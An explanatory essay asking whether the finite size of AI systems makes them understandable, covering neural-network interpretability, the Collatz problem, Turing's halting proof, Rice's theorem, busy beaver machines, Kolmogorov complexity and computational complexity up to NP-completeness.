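# Does finite complexity make advanced AI systems understandable to humans?

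## The argument that a finite system can be understood

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system in use today consists of a computer program and a file of numbers, both of finite length. Such a system has finite complexity, meaning that it can be completely described, even if the description is very long and its consequences are hard to work out. One could argue from this that humans must be able to understand any AI system, at least with enough effort. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have produced results that bear on this argument since the 1930s.

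The reasoning behind it takes four lines:

1. An AI system is a finite program with finitely many parameters (the numbers in the file).
2. People can inspect every line of the program and every parameter.
3. People can in principle understand anything that is finite and open to inspection.
4. Therefore people can understand the AI system.

The argument is appealing because people already understand the other machines they build this way. A mechanic takes the engine apart, and a programmer who has the source code traces the fault to a line. Neural networks, the systems that most of the dispute concerns, even seem easier to understand than brains. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have all the information about a trained network and can run any experiment on it they like, which no neuroscientist can say of a brain.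 Some people also suspect that anyone who rejects the conclusion must believe the system contains something beyond arithmetic.

Premises 1 and 2 are well supported. On 29 October 2026, the French company Mistral published the parameters of its model Mistral Large 4 on the download site Hugging Face (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), and anyone can now open the file. Many leading systems are less open. People use systems such as Google's Gemini mainly through online services, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. But Google's engineers can inspect Gemini's parameters, so secrecy limits who can inspect a system without weakening the argument.

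The dispute is about premise 3. Lillicrap and Kording grant that researchers can have a complete description of a trained network and its computations, but report that neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how the processing works. They could not explain how a network classifies an image as a cat except by pointing to the numbers and the elementary operations. They were writing in 2019, about networks far smaller than today's, so their report is out of date as a survey of what people know. It still shows that people can have a complete description of a network without understanding it. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether more work would lead to that understanding.

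### What the numbers in the file do

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed rule, often one that replaces a negative total with zero. With inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25, the total is 1 and the unit passes on 1. If the second weight is −1 instead, the total is −0.5 and the unit passes on 0. The weights, together with a smaller number of similar constants, are the network's parameters. Once engineers have fixed the layout of the units, the parameters determine what the network computes.

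A training program sets the values of a neural network's parameters automatically. It starts with random values, runs the network on an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one. It then calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the error, changes each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with more examples.

A language model is a neural network that processes text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into numbers, and the network produces a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch over two months on about 4,000 specialised processors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*. Between the preview and the release, the company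 gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and feedback), and its score on a coding test rose from 28% to 41%. This training changed the numbers inside the network, and the skills behind the gain are in those numbers rather than in code that an engineer wrote.

Programmers write each line of ordinary software for a reason, whereas a parameter in a neural network has its value because that value, together with all the others, reduced errors in training. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and teachers explain those lines to students every year. After training, however, what the network has learned about the objects is stored in millions of weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that these systems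 are "grown more than they are built".

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that, for now, people best understand networks through their recipe of layout, learning rule and measure of error. It isn't clear that people understand even the recipe. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that mathematicians can prove training will reach a single solution for a linear model, which only multiplies inputs by weights and adds. Deep networks had no such guarantee, and Lipton thought nobody understood why their training procedures worked so well. Even someone who knows the recipe still has to find out what the trained network will do.

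### Four tests of understanding

"Understand" can mean several things, and premise 3 is much safer on some readings than on others. Four tests separate them:

- having the full description of the system;
- finding its output for one given input;
- answering a question about all its inputs, such as whether any of them ever leads to a certain output;
- holding an explanation of the system that is short enough to use.

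A nine-line program is enough to show that these are different. It takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this until the number reaches 1 and counts the steps.

```
read n
steps = 0
while n is not 1:
    if n is even:
        n = n / 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
print steps
```

Anyone who has read the program has its full description. To find the output for one input, they only have to follow the steps. Starting from 26, the program reaches 1 in 10 steps, while from 27 it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111. But nobody knows whether it finishes for every starting number, a question mathematicians call the Collatz problem. Computers have tried every number up to 10<sup>20</sup> without finding an exception, but there is no proof. Nobody has found a short rule, either, that gives the number of steps without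 going through them.

Deleting "3 *" from the seventh line makes an odd number go up by only one. Every number above 1 then shrinks within two steps (an odd number such as 27 becomes 28 and then 14), so the program must finish whatever the input. The same reasoning shows that a starting number below a million never needs more than 40 steps. People pass all four tests on this program but only the first two on the original, although the code is almost identical.

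Passing one of these tests also doesn't require passing the ones before it. The owner of a pocket calculator can explain it briefly and well by saying that it does arithmetic, even if she has never seen its circuit diagram. But she is taking the maker's word that this explanation holds for every input, and someone with the diagram would have to check that it does.

Lipton suggests that a person fully understands a model only if they can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in "reasonable" time. He calls this property simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses much the same definition. Its experiments limit the depth of decision trees, which are flow charts of questions about the input, so that a person can follow them.

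### Thirty-three thousand years of reading

A large language model is far outside that range. The preview of Mistral's Large 4 has a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, according to company documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). A person who read one parameter a second, without sleep, would need about 33,000 years to read them all.

Calculating an output by hand would be quicker than reading the file, because Large 4 uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. It has 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, but uses only four of them at each step, plus one that is always on. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports about 52 billion active parameters in the released version. Each takes part in roughly one multiplication per token. At one multiplication a second, a person would need about 1,650 years to produce a single token, which may be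 only part of a word.

Lipton had noticed the same gap in decision trees, where the whole tree can grow much faster than the path a single prediction follows. He proposed treating the size of a model and the work of one prediction as separate obstacles. He admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought human limits would keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That ambiguity seems too small to make the calculation feasible here. At one multiplication per second, a person could do 28,800 of the 52 billion in an eight-hour day, which is short by a factor of nearly two million.

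These figures are not enough to reject premise 3, though. People can understand a telephone directory without reading it from cover to cover. In a directory with a million entries, a reader can find any name in about 20 comparisons by repeatedly opening the remaining pages at the middle. The directory is easy to understand because its entries follow a single order and each one makes sense by itself.

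Parameters mostly lack that second property, which Lipton calls decomposability. A weight can be hard to interpret even in a linear model, and Large 4 has a trillion weights. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system.

A short program can still be hard to understand, as the Collatz program shows, and mathematicians have known since 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. A system made of simple parts can also be hard to understand. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person cannot work out a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules. Lipton concludes that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep decision tree, although people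 usually consider decision trees understandable and neural networks not.

Lillicrap and Kording look instead at compressibility, an idea mathematicians made exact in the 1960s. They ask whether a short set of rules can do the same job as the long description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For the board game Go, nobody knows a compact set of rules that says how good a position is. Lillicrap and Kording expect any system with broad human-like ability to be at least as hard to compress as Go, because its information comes from the world, which is full of oddities. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No short set of rules yields those facts, so a system that knows them has to store them all.

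This argument rests on plausibility and some evidence. Engineers had not easily compressed networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording add that people cannot understand the compressed versions either. If they are right, no short description can replace the network. But a description that leaves out some details might still explain how the network retrieves facts, or show whether it will ever produce a particular harmful output, and that would be enough for many purposes.

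### "In principle"

Premise 3 includes the phrase "in principle", but the conclusion omits it. Understanding something in principle assumes a person who has unlimited time and paper and makes no mistakes. Such a person could calculate any one output of a neural network, since the arithmetic for each token ends after a fixed number of operations. They could even answer questions about all inputs by trying every one, because a language model accepts a limited amount of text at once.

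Checking every possible input is feasible for a pocket calculator. There are 10<sup>16</sup> pairs of whole numbers of up to eight digits, and a machine that checked a billion additions a second would finish in under four months. Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens. Even if its vocabulary had only a thousand tokens, the number of possible full-length inputs would be about three million digits long, so no one will ever check them all, although the number is finite.

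People have only a few decades and a poor memory, but they also have computers, which the calculations about reading a model by eye leave out. A reduced version of Large 4 runs on four processors, so anyone with that hardware can find its output for a given input by running it. They may still have no idea what it would do with the next input.

Lillicrap and Kording end by suggesting that researchers may eventually understand a trained network in a meaningful way, that this may be impossible, or that some future superhuman system may understand it when humans can't. Some philosophers would reject the last possibility, because they hold that people with enough tools and time can understand anything that has an explanation.

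Premise 3 is true but nearly trivial if "understand" means having the full description. It would be informative if "understand" meant having an explanation short enough to use, but the two nine-line programs are equally finite and so far only one of them has such an explanation. We do not yet know which of the four tests people can pass on the large networks now in use, with the time, memory and machines they have, or how much the networks' finiteness would help them pass.

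## 1936 onward: short programs with undecidable behaviour

Nobody has proved that the nine-line Collatz program finishes for every starting number, but somebody may still do so. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can ever determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt (finish) or run for ever. Mathematicians call a question decidable if some procedure always finishes with the right answer, however much time and memory it needs, so Turing's question, the halting problem, is undecidable.

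Someone who runs the program learns the answer only if it halts. If it is still running after a year, it might halt the next day or never.

### Turing's proof

In its usual modern form, the proof starts by supposing that somebody has written a program called `halts`. It takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always finishes with a correct "yes" or "no". A program's text is just data, so it can serve as an input, even to the program itself. Anyone who had `halts` could then write this:

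```
read p
if halts(p, p) is "yes":
    repeat for ever
else:
    stop
```

Call this program Contrary. It reads the text of a program p, uses `halts` to find out what p would do with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. The contradiction appears when someone runs Contrary on its own text:

1. If `halts` returns "yes", Contrary repeats for ever, so the right answer was "no".
2. If `halts` returns "no", Contrary stops, so the right answer was "yes".
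3. `halts` is wrong in both cases, although it was supposed to be always right. So no such program can exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, in the same order. Each cell records whether the program in that row halts on the text in that column. Contrary does the opposite of what each diagonal cell records, so it differs from every row in at least one cell, even though it is a program and should have a row of its own.

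An engineer could patch `halts` to give the right answer about Contrary, but the patched checker is a different program, and somebody could build a new Contrary around it. Every checker fails on some program, though not necessarily the same one.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost every other question about what programs do. His theorem concerns properties of behaviour, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input, if it halts and gives one. "Doubles every number" is such a property, since two programs with the same outputs either both have it or both lack it. "Has fewer than 100 lines" is a property of the text, and anyone can check it by counting. "Finishes within a thousand steps" isn't a property of behaviour in Rice's sense either, because a fast program and a slow one can give the same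 outputs.

A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice proved that every non-trivial property of behaviour is undecidable.

The proof shows that a checker for any such property would also solve the halting problem. Take doubling as the property, and suppose somebody has a checker that is right about every program. To find out whether some program M halts on an input x, they write a new program:

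```
read n
run M on x and ignore its output
print 2 * n
```

If M halts on x, the new program reaches its last line and doubles every number. If M runs for ever, the new program never gets past its second line and prints nothing. A checker that could decide whether the new program doubles every number could therefore also decide whether M halts on x. Turing had already proved that no procedure can decide this for every M and x, so the doubling checker can't exist.

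The same construction works for other properties if we replace the last line with a program that has the property, provided that a program that never halts lacks it. If a program that never halts has the property, the argument works for the opposite property instead, and a checker for one can check the other by reversing its answer.

### The busy beaver game

Turing's and Rice's proofs use programs that nobody would write for any other purpose, which leaves open whether the behaviour of very short programs is easier to determine. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game to produce very simple examples of things that no program can compute. The game is played with Turing machines, the imaginary computers that Turing reasoned about when, as Spektrum's *Fleißige Biber* points out, no real ones existed.

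A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. It also has a few states and a table with one row per state. Each row has one instruction for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. An instruction gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. One entry in the table makes the machine halt.

Every machine in Radó's game starts on a tape of 0s. Some machines halt and others run for ever. The busy beaver number S(n) is the most steps that a halting machine with n states can take. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the known values: S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21, S(4) is 107 and S(5) is 47,176,870.

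No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, it could also decide whether any n-state machine halts when started on a blank tape, by running the machine for S(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt, because S(n) is the most steps that any halting n-state machine takes. But the halting problem is undecidable even for machines that start on a blank tape, so no such program can exist.

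People can still find individual values, and have found more than experts expected. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case looked "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady published a proof of the four-state value in 1983, then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was proving that no other five-state machine halts later. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in the names of their states or in entries that the machine never reaches. Removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines to check. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up a website, bbchallenge.org, where volunteers could share the work.

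The volunteers wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in some family halt and returns "unknown" for the rest. Most deciders look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no halting situation, and has no exit. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. In the same way, someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 will never reach 7, because they never leave the even numbers.

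The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines starts repeating a pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, far too many for any computer to run one at a time. In the spring of 2024, a contributor who goes by mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Coq works through all 181 million machines in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The July edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on this research, reports that volunteers finished a second version that month for another proof checker, Lean, and that Anthropic's Claude did much of the translation.

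The winning machine turned out to be easy to explain. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, describes a short equivalent program that the mathematician Pascal Michel found in 1993. It starts with x = 0 and divides x by 3 at each step. If the remainder is 0, the next x is (5x + 18)/3, and if the remainder is 1, it is (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, the program halts. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, and its fifteenth number, 12,284, is the first to leave a remainder of 2. The run is unusually long, since about one number in three leaves that remainder.

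### Antihydra

One more state is enough to make the problem much harder. This is the full description of a six-state machine called Antihydra, in which "1, right, B" means write 1, move right and go to state B:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, right, B | 1, right, A |
| B | 0, left, C | 1, left, E |
| C | 1, left, D | 1, left, C |
| D | 1, left, A | 0, left, B |
| E | 1, left, F | 1, right, E |
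| F | halt | 0, right, A |

Nobody knows whether Antihydra halts, even though researchers know exactly what it does. They have proved that the table is equivalent to a simple rule for generating a sequence of numbers, starting with 8. If the current number x is even, the next is 3x/2, and if it is odd, the next is (3x − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine halts if, at any point, the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

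One can keep score by adding 2 for each even number and subtracting 1 for each odd number, so that the machine halts if the score ever falls to −1. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, as if someone were tossing a coin. If they really were coin tosses, the chance P(n) of ever reaching −1 from a score of n would satisfy

P(n) = ½ P(n − 1) + ½ P(n + 2),

because the next toss takes the score either down by 1 or up by 2. The solution is P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)<sup>n+1</sup>, or about 0.618<sup>n+1</sup>, so each extra point cuts the chance by more than a third. Researchers have followed the rule for about 275 billion steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, and by then the score was above 137 billion. On the coin-tossing model, the chance that Antihydra will ever halt is a decimal point followed by more than 28 billion zeros before the first other digit.

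That is overwhelming evidence but not a proof, because each number is determined by the one before rather than chosen at random. A proof would have to show that a long enough run of mostly odd numbers never occurs anywhere in the endless sequence. Each step roughly multiplies the number by 3/2 and rounds the result, and mathematicians have long been unable to prove how evenly the fractional parts of such products are spread.

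The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz problem, though Brubaker stresses that nobody knows an exact link between the two, and solving one wouldn't automatically solve the other. If the Collatz program finishes for a particular starting number, running it will eventually confirm that. But Antihydra has only one starting point and probably never finishes, which no amount of running can confirm.

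Antihydra's discovery in 2024 means that nobody can determine S(6) without settling a question of this kind. Other six-state machines are hard to analyse because they run for so long before halting. The longest-running one known to halt takes too many steps to write in ordinary notation. The number is roughly a tower of tens (10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on) whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a tower of about eight tens. Researchers could show that the machine halts only by proving rules that skip over enormous numbers of steps.

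They have nevertheless settled nearly all of the roughly 33 billion six-state machines that need checking. The September edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) lists 797 machines as undecided at the end of that month and credits much of the recent progress to AI solvers. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), although they present this as continuing a tradition of such predictions, which has a poor record.

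AI systems have also helped find exact rules for undecided machines. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini that simulates a machine, condenses its behaviour into equations and proves in Lean that the equations are correct. The system produced rules for 11 six-state machines that had no documented analysis, according to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026). It is still unknown whether those machines halt.

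A short, complete description of a system doesn't guarantee that people can find out what it will do, and even a short, exact explanation may not be enough. Antihydra's table fits on a card, and anyone can learn the machine's rule in a minute and use it to calculate the next number. But nobody yet knows how to determine whether the machine ever halts.

For some larger machines, the usual methods of mathematics can't determine whether they halt. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches through every proof from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics, and halts if it finds a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. So if the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms are consistent, the machine runs for ever, but nobody can prove this from those axioms. Researchers have since proposed smaller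 machines with the same property, including one with 432 states that has not yet been verified.

### Do these theorems apply to AI?

Several writers have used the theorems to argue that nobody can guarantee what an AI system will do. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) cites Rice's theorem as closely related to his claim that people can't predict the specific actions of an AI smarter than they are. OpEdNews' *Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment* gives an argument much like Rice's proof, in which a computer does something harmful if and only if a given program halts. Anyone who could always predict harm could then solve the halting problem, so nobody can do this. An article from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, *8 квадрильйонів років на перевірку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), makes the stronger claim that Rice's theorem makes it mathematically impossible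 to guarantee that an AI will behave safely in every situation.

The OpEdNews argument is right that no checker can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and harmful ones, but checking whether one particular model is safe doesn't require such a checker. A programming-languages researcher made this reply in an online discussion, and concluded that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to predicting a particular system. Some programs are easy to predict, such as one consisting of the single line `print "hello"`. The theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but that program need not be the one we want to check. The programs in the proofs are built to defeat a checker, like Contrary, which contains its own checker and does the opposite of the verdict. A model that answers customers' emails is not built like that.

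For some individual programs, such as Antihydra, nobody has yet been able to determine whether they halt. An AI system might also have behaviour that nobody can determine, but showing this would require an argument about that particular system. Rice's theorem doesn't provide one, because it concerns the set of all programs and holds whether or not anyone builds an AI.

The second part of the programming-languages reply is that Rice's theorem concerns what a program does with unlimited running time, whereas people usually want to know what a system will do today or in the next ten years. Whether a program prints a certain word within a million steps on a given input is decidable, because anyone can run it for that long and check.

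Most of the AI systems in the dispute have limits of this kind. A language model accepts a limited amount of text, so if the software also limits the length of its replies, every run finishes. One could then determine whether any input leads to a particular output by trying them all. This also works when the software picks tokens at random, since one can check whether the output has any chance of appearing.

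There are too many inputs to test them all, even for a model that accepts a thousandth as much text as Large 4. Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts 1,000 tokens at a time, which is a page or two of English. There are 100,000 choices for the first position, 10<sup>10</sup> for the first two positions together, and 10<sup>5000</sup> for all thousand. A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup>. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10<sup>80</sup>) were such a computer, the total would be about 10<sup>115</sup>.

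Those who cite Rice have a better case with AI agents, which are models that software runs repeatedly, with access to files and the ability to write and run programs. If a user asks an agent to run a program and report when it finishes, the agent will report only if the program halts. If the agent had unlimited time and storage, no checker could determine whether it would report for every program a user might supply. Real agents have finite storage, which makes the question decidable. A deterministic computer with fixed memory and no further input has a finite number of possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2466</sup> possible states, so this check is no more practical than trying every input to a language model.

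Rice's theorem also allows checkers that sometimes return "unknown", as the busy beaver deciders do. Those deciders, together with 13 individual proofs, settled every five-state machine. Engineers could use such a checker and refuse to run any system it can't settle, though they would reject some safe systems. It is much less clear whether this would work for large neural networks, because the theorem also allows a checker that returns "unknown" for all of them.

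For real AI systems, then, the main barrier is computing time. This argument also appears in the Ukrainian article, and it is stronger than the one from Rice's theorem. By the article's figures, a computer that needed 77 years to find the shortest route through 20 cities by trying every order would need 8.4 quadrillion years for 30. Yet logistics companies plan routes for thousands of lorries in seconds every day, because they accept routes a few per cent longer than the shortest. Trying every input is likewise only one way to check a neural network, and the figure of 10<sup>5000</sup> applies only to that method.

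## 1964 to 1988: measuring size and measuring time

Trying every input takes too long, but a cleverer method might be fast enough. That depends on how many steps are needed to answer the question, which can't be determined from the length of the system's description. In the 1960s mathematicians learned to measure both the length of the shortest description and the number of steps, and proved that a system with a very short description can require an enormous number of steps.

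### The shortest program

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived independently at the measure of size. Solomonoff set it out in full in 1964, a year before Kolmogorov, but mathematicians named it after Kolmogorov. It applies to any string of 0s and 1s, and so to any computer file. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it:

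K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where |p| is the number of bits in the program p, and U(p) = x means that p, run in the programming language U, prints x and stops.

A string of a million 1s has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. So do the first million binary digits of π, which look random but follow from a short formula. But the shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

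The value depends on the language, but only up to a point. Anyone can run a Python program in another language by first adding an interpreter, which is a program that carries out Python instructions. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, therefore,

K<sub>A</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>B</sub>(x) + c,

where c is roughly the length of an interpreter for B written in A, and is the same for every x. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem. An interpreter of a million bits would make almost no difference to the complexity of Mistral's Large 4, whose file contains something like ten trillion bits. But it would be far longer than the nine-line Collatz program, so the complexity of a very short string means little unless everyone agrees on a language.

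Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, and one can prove this by counting. There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, but fewer than 2<sup>n−19</sup> programs that are at least 20 bits shorter. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself.

The files that people care about are rarely typical in this sense, and a trained network's file certainly isn't. If engineers can repeat a training run exactly, the training code, the training data and the random starting values together make up a program that prints the parameters, so the file's complexity can't be much greater than their combined length. This limit may not be useful for a large language model, because the training data can be longer than the file.

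### What nobody can compute or prove about size

Compressing a file can show that it has a short description, but showing that it has no shorter one is much harder. The obvious method, running every program from the shortest up until one prints the file, can fail because some programs run forever. No procedure can identify all of these programs, because the halting problem is undecidable.

No other method works for every string either. Suppose somebody has written a program `K` that computes the complexity of any string. They could then write:

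```
for each string s, shortest first:
    if K(s) > 1,000,000:
        print s
        stop
```

This program prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction if the program itself, including `K`, takes up less than a million bits. If `K` is too long for that, the programmer can raise the threshold. Each extra zero multiplies the threshold by ten but adds only a few bits to the program, so the threshold eventually exceeds the program's length. Therefore, no program can compute K for every string.

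In the early 1970s Chaitin turned this into a theorem about proofs. He considered formal theories, meaning sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. Instead of computing K, his program searches for a proof about it:

```
for each proof in the theory, shortest first:
    if it proves "K(s) > L" for some string s:
        print s
        stop
```

The length of this program hardly depends on L, since writing a larger number takes only a few more digits. So for a large enough L, the program is shorter than L bits. If it ever found a proof that some string s has no program that short, it would print s, and the theory would have proved something false. A theory that proves only truths therefore has a limit L such that it can't prove any particular string is more complex than L, even though all but finitely many strings are.

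The limit is surprisingly low, about the length of a program that searches through proofs. A 748-state machine does this for the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, and its table would fit in a few kilobytes. So nobody can prove from those axioms that Large 4 has no equivalent program of, say, a hundred kilobytes. Hardly anyone believes that such a program exists, but the evidence against it has to come from failed attempts at compression and from arguments like Lillicrap and Kording's about how many odd facts a system must store.

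Chaitin's theorem applies to programs that may run for any length of time. If we count only programs that print the file within a fixed number of steps, a computer could in principle try them all, so the shortest one is computable. A program that took longer than the age of the universe to produce one answer wouldn't help anybody, so a time limit can exclude it without any practical loss.

### Some programs have no large shortcut

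*On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) gave the study of running time its name and first general theorems. It classified infinite sequences of 0s and 1s by how quickly a Turing machine with several tapes could print them. A sequence belongs to the class S<sub>T</sub> if some machine prints its first n digits in at most T(n) steps.

They proved that doubling the machine's speed doesn't change these classes. A machine can store two symbols in each cell of its tape and do the work of two steps in one, so a sequence in S<sub>T</sub> is also in the class with half that time limit. A sequence's class depends on how quickly the number of steps grows as n grows, not on how fast the hardware is.

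They then used a diagonal argument, like Turing's, to show that no time limit is enough for every sequence a machine can print. They listed all the sequences in S<sub>T</sub> and described a machine that prints a new one, whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first sequence, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. Printing this new sequence takes more time than T allows.

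The modern version, the time hierarchy theorem, applies the same idea to programs that answer yes or no. One can see how it works by giving Contrary, the impossible program from Turing's proof, a time limit:

```
read p
n = length of p in bits
run p on p for at most 2^n steps
if p has printed "yes" and stopped:
    print "no"
else:
    print "yes"
```

Unlike Contrary, which needs a halting checker, Timed Contrary needs only a clock, so anyone could write it. It always finishes, but it takes somewhat more than 2<sup>n</sup> steps because it has to count steps as well as run p.

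Suppose a program called Quick always gives the same answers as Timed Contrary but never needs more than 2<sup>n</sup> steps. If we give both programs the text of Quick, Quick finishes within the limit, so Timed Contrary prints the opposite of Quick's answer. That contradicts the assumption that they always agree, so Quick can't exist.

Timed Contrary is short, always finishes and has no large shortcut. For a text of 1,000 bits it may need 2<sup>1000</sup> steps, and no other program can avoid this for every text. The answer is obvious for some texts, such as a p whose first line is `print "no"` and whose second is `stop`.

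Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that no procedure can decide, for every sequence a machine prints, whether some other machine could print it within a given time limit. So there is no general test for whether a program has a shortcut. People have to look for shortcuts case by case, or prove that a particular problem has none.

### Polynomial and exponential cost

In the early 1960s, researchers who studied problems with finitely many possible solutions were usually satisfied once they had proved that a method would finish. Jack Edmonds thought this was not enough. He studied matching problems, such as pairing up as many people as possible when only some pairs get along. A hundred people can be paired off in about 3 × 10<sup>78</sup> ways, but in 1965 Edmonds published a method that would take about a hundred million steps, because the number of steps grows roughly as the fourth power of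 the number of people. He wrote that, in practice, this kind of difference often matters more than the difference between finite and infinite.

A cost is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if it grows like 2<sup>n</sup>, so that each increase of one in n multiplies the work. The table compares n³ with 2<sup>n</sup>, for a computer that does 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second:

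| Size n | n³ steps | 2<sup>n</sup> steps | Time for 2<sup>n</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about 10<sup>−15</sup> seconds |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | about a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | about 40,000 years |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> | about 5 × 10<sup>34</sup> years |

In the same amount of time, a computer a thousand times faster could solve problems ten times as large with the n³ method, but with the 2<sup>n</sup> method it could add only about 10 to n.

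The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is named after Edmonds and Alan Cobham, who made a similar proposal in 1964. It holds that a problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. One advantage of this definition is that it hardly depends on the machine. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that replacing a Turing machine that has several tapes with one that has a single tape at most squares the number of steps, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

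The thesis has obvious exceptions. Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a method taking 1.00000001<sup>n</sup> steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n<sup>10000</sup>. The time hierarchy theorem also guarantees that there are problems whose only polynomial methods are impractical, and the encyclopedia article *Time hierarchy theorem* gives the example of problems that a computer can solve in n<sup>5000</sup> steps but not in n<sup>4999</sup>. Aaronson defends the thesis because experience has so often shown polynomial methods to be usable and exponential ones unusable.

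### Finding and checking

Finding out whether any of the numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58 and 66 add up to 121 could mean trying all 64 possible selections. But if somebody suggests 14, 41 and 66, anyone can check the answer with two additions. Each extra number in the list doubles the number of selections and adds at most one addition to the check. With 100 numbers, trying every selection would take the 40,000 years in the table. Cleverer methods are much faster, but every known method that works for all such lists still takes exponential time.

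P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence, such as the selection of 14, 41 and 66, that a program can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, a question called the P versus NP problem.

In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that one problem in NP, satisfiability (SAT), is as hard as any other. In SAT, each letter stands for true or false, and the problem is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition in a list, such as "a or not b or c". Cook showed how to describe the complete run of any checking program as such a list. Some letters record the contents of the computer's memory at each step. The conditions require each step to follow from the previous one and the run to end with the program accepting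 the evidence. All the conditions can be met together exactly when acceptable evidence exists, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

A problem in NP with this property is NP-complete. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete, including the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. If anyone finds a polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem, all the others have one too.

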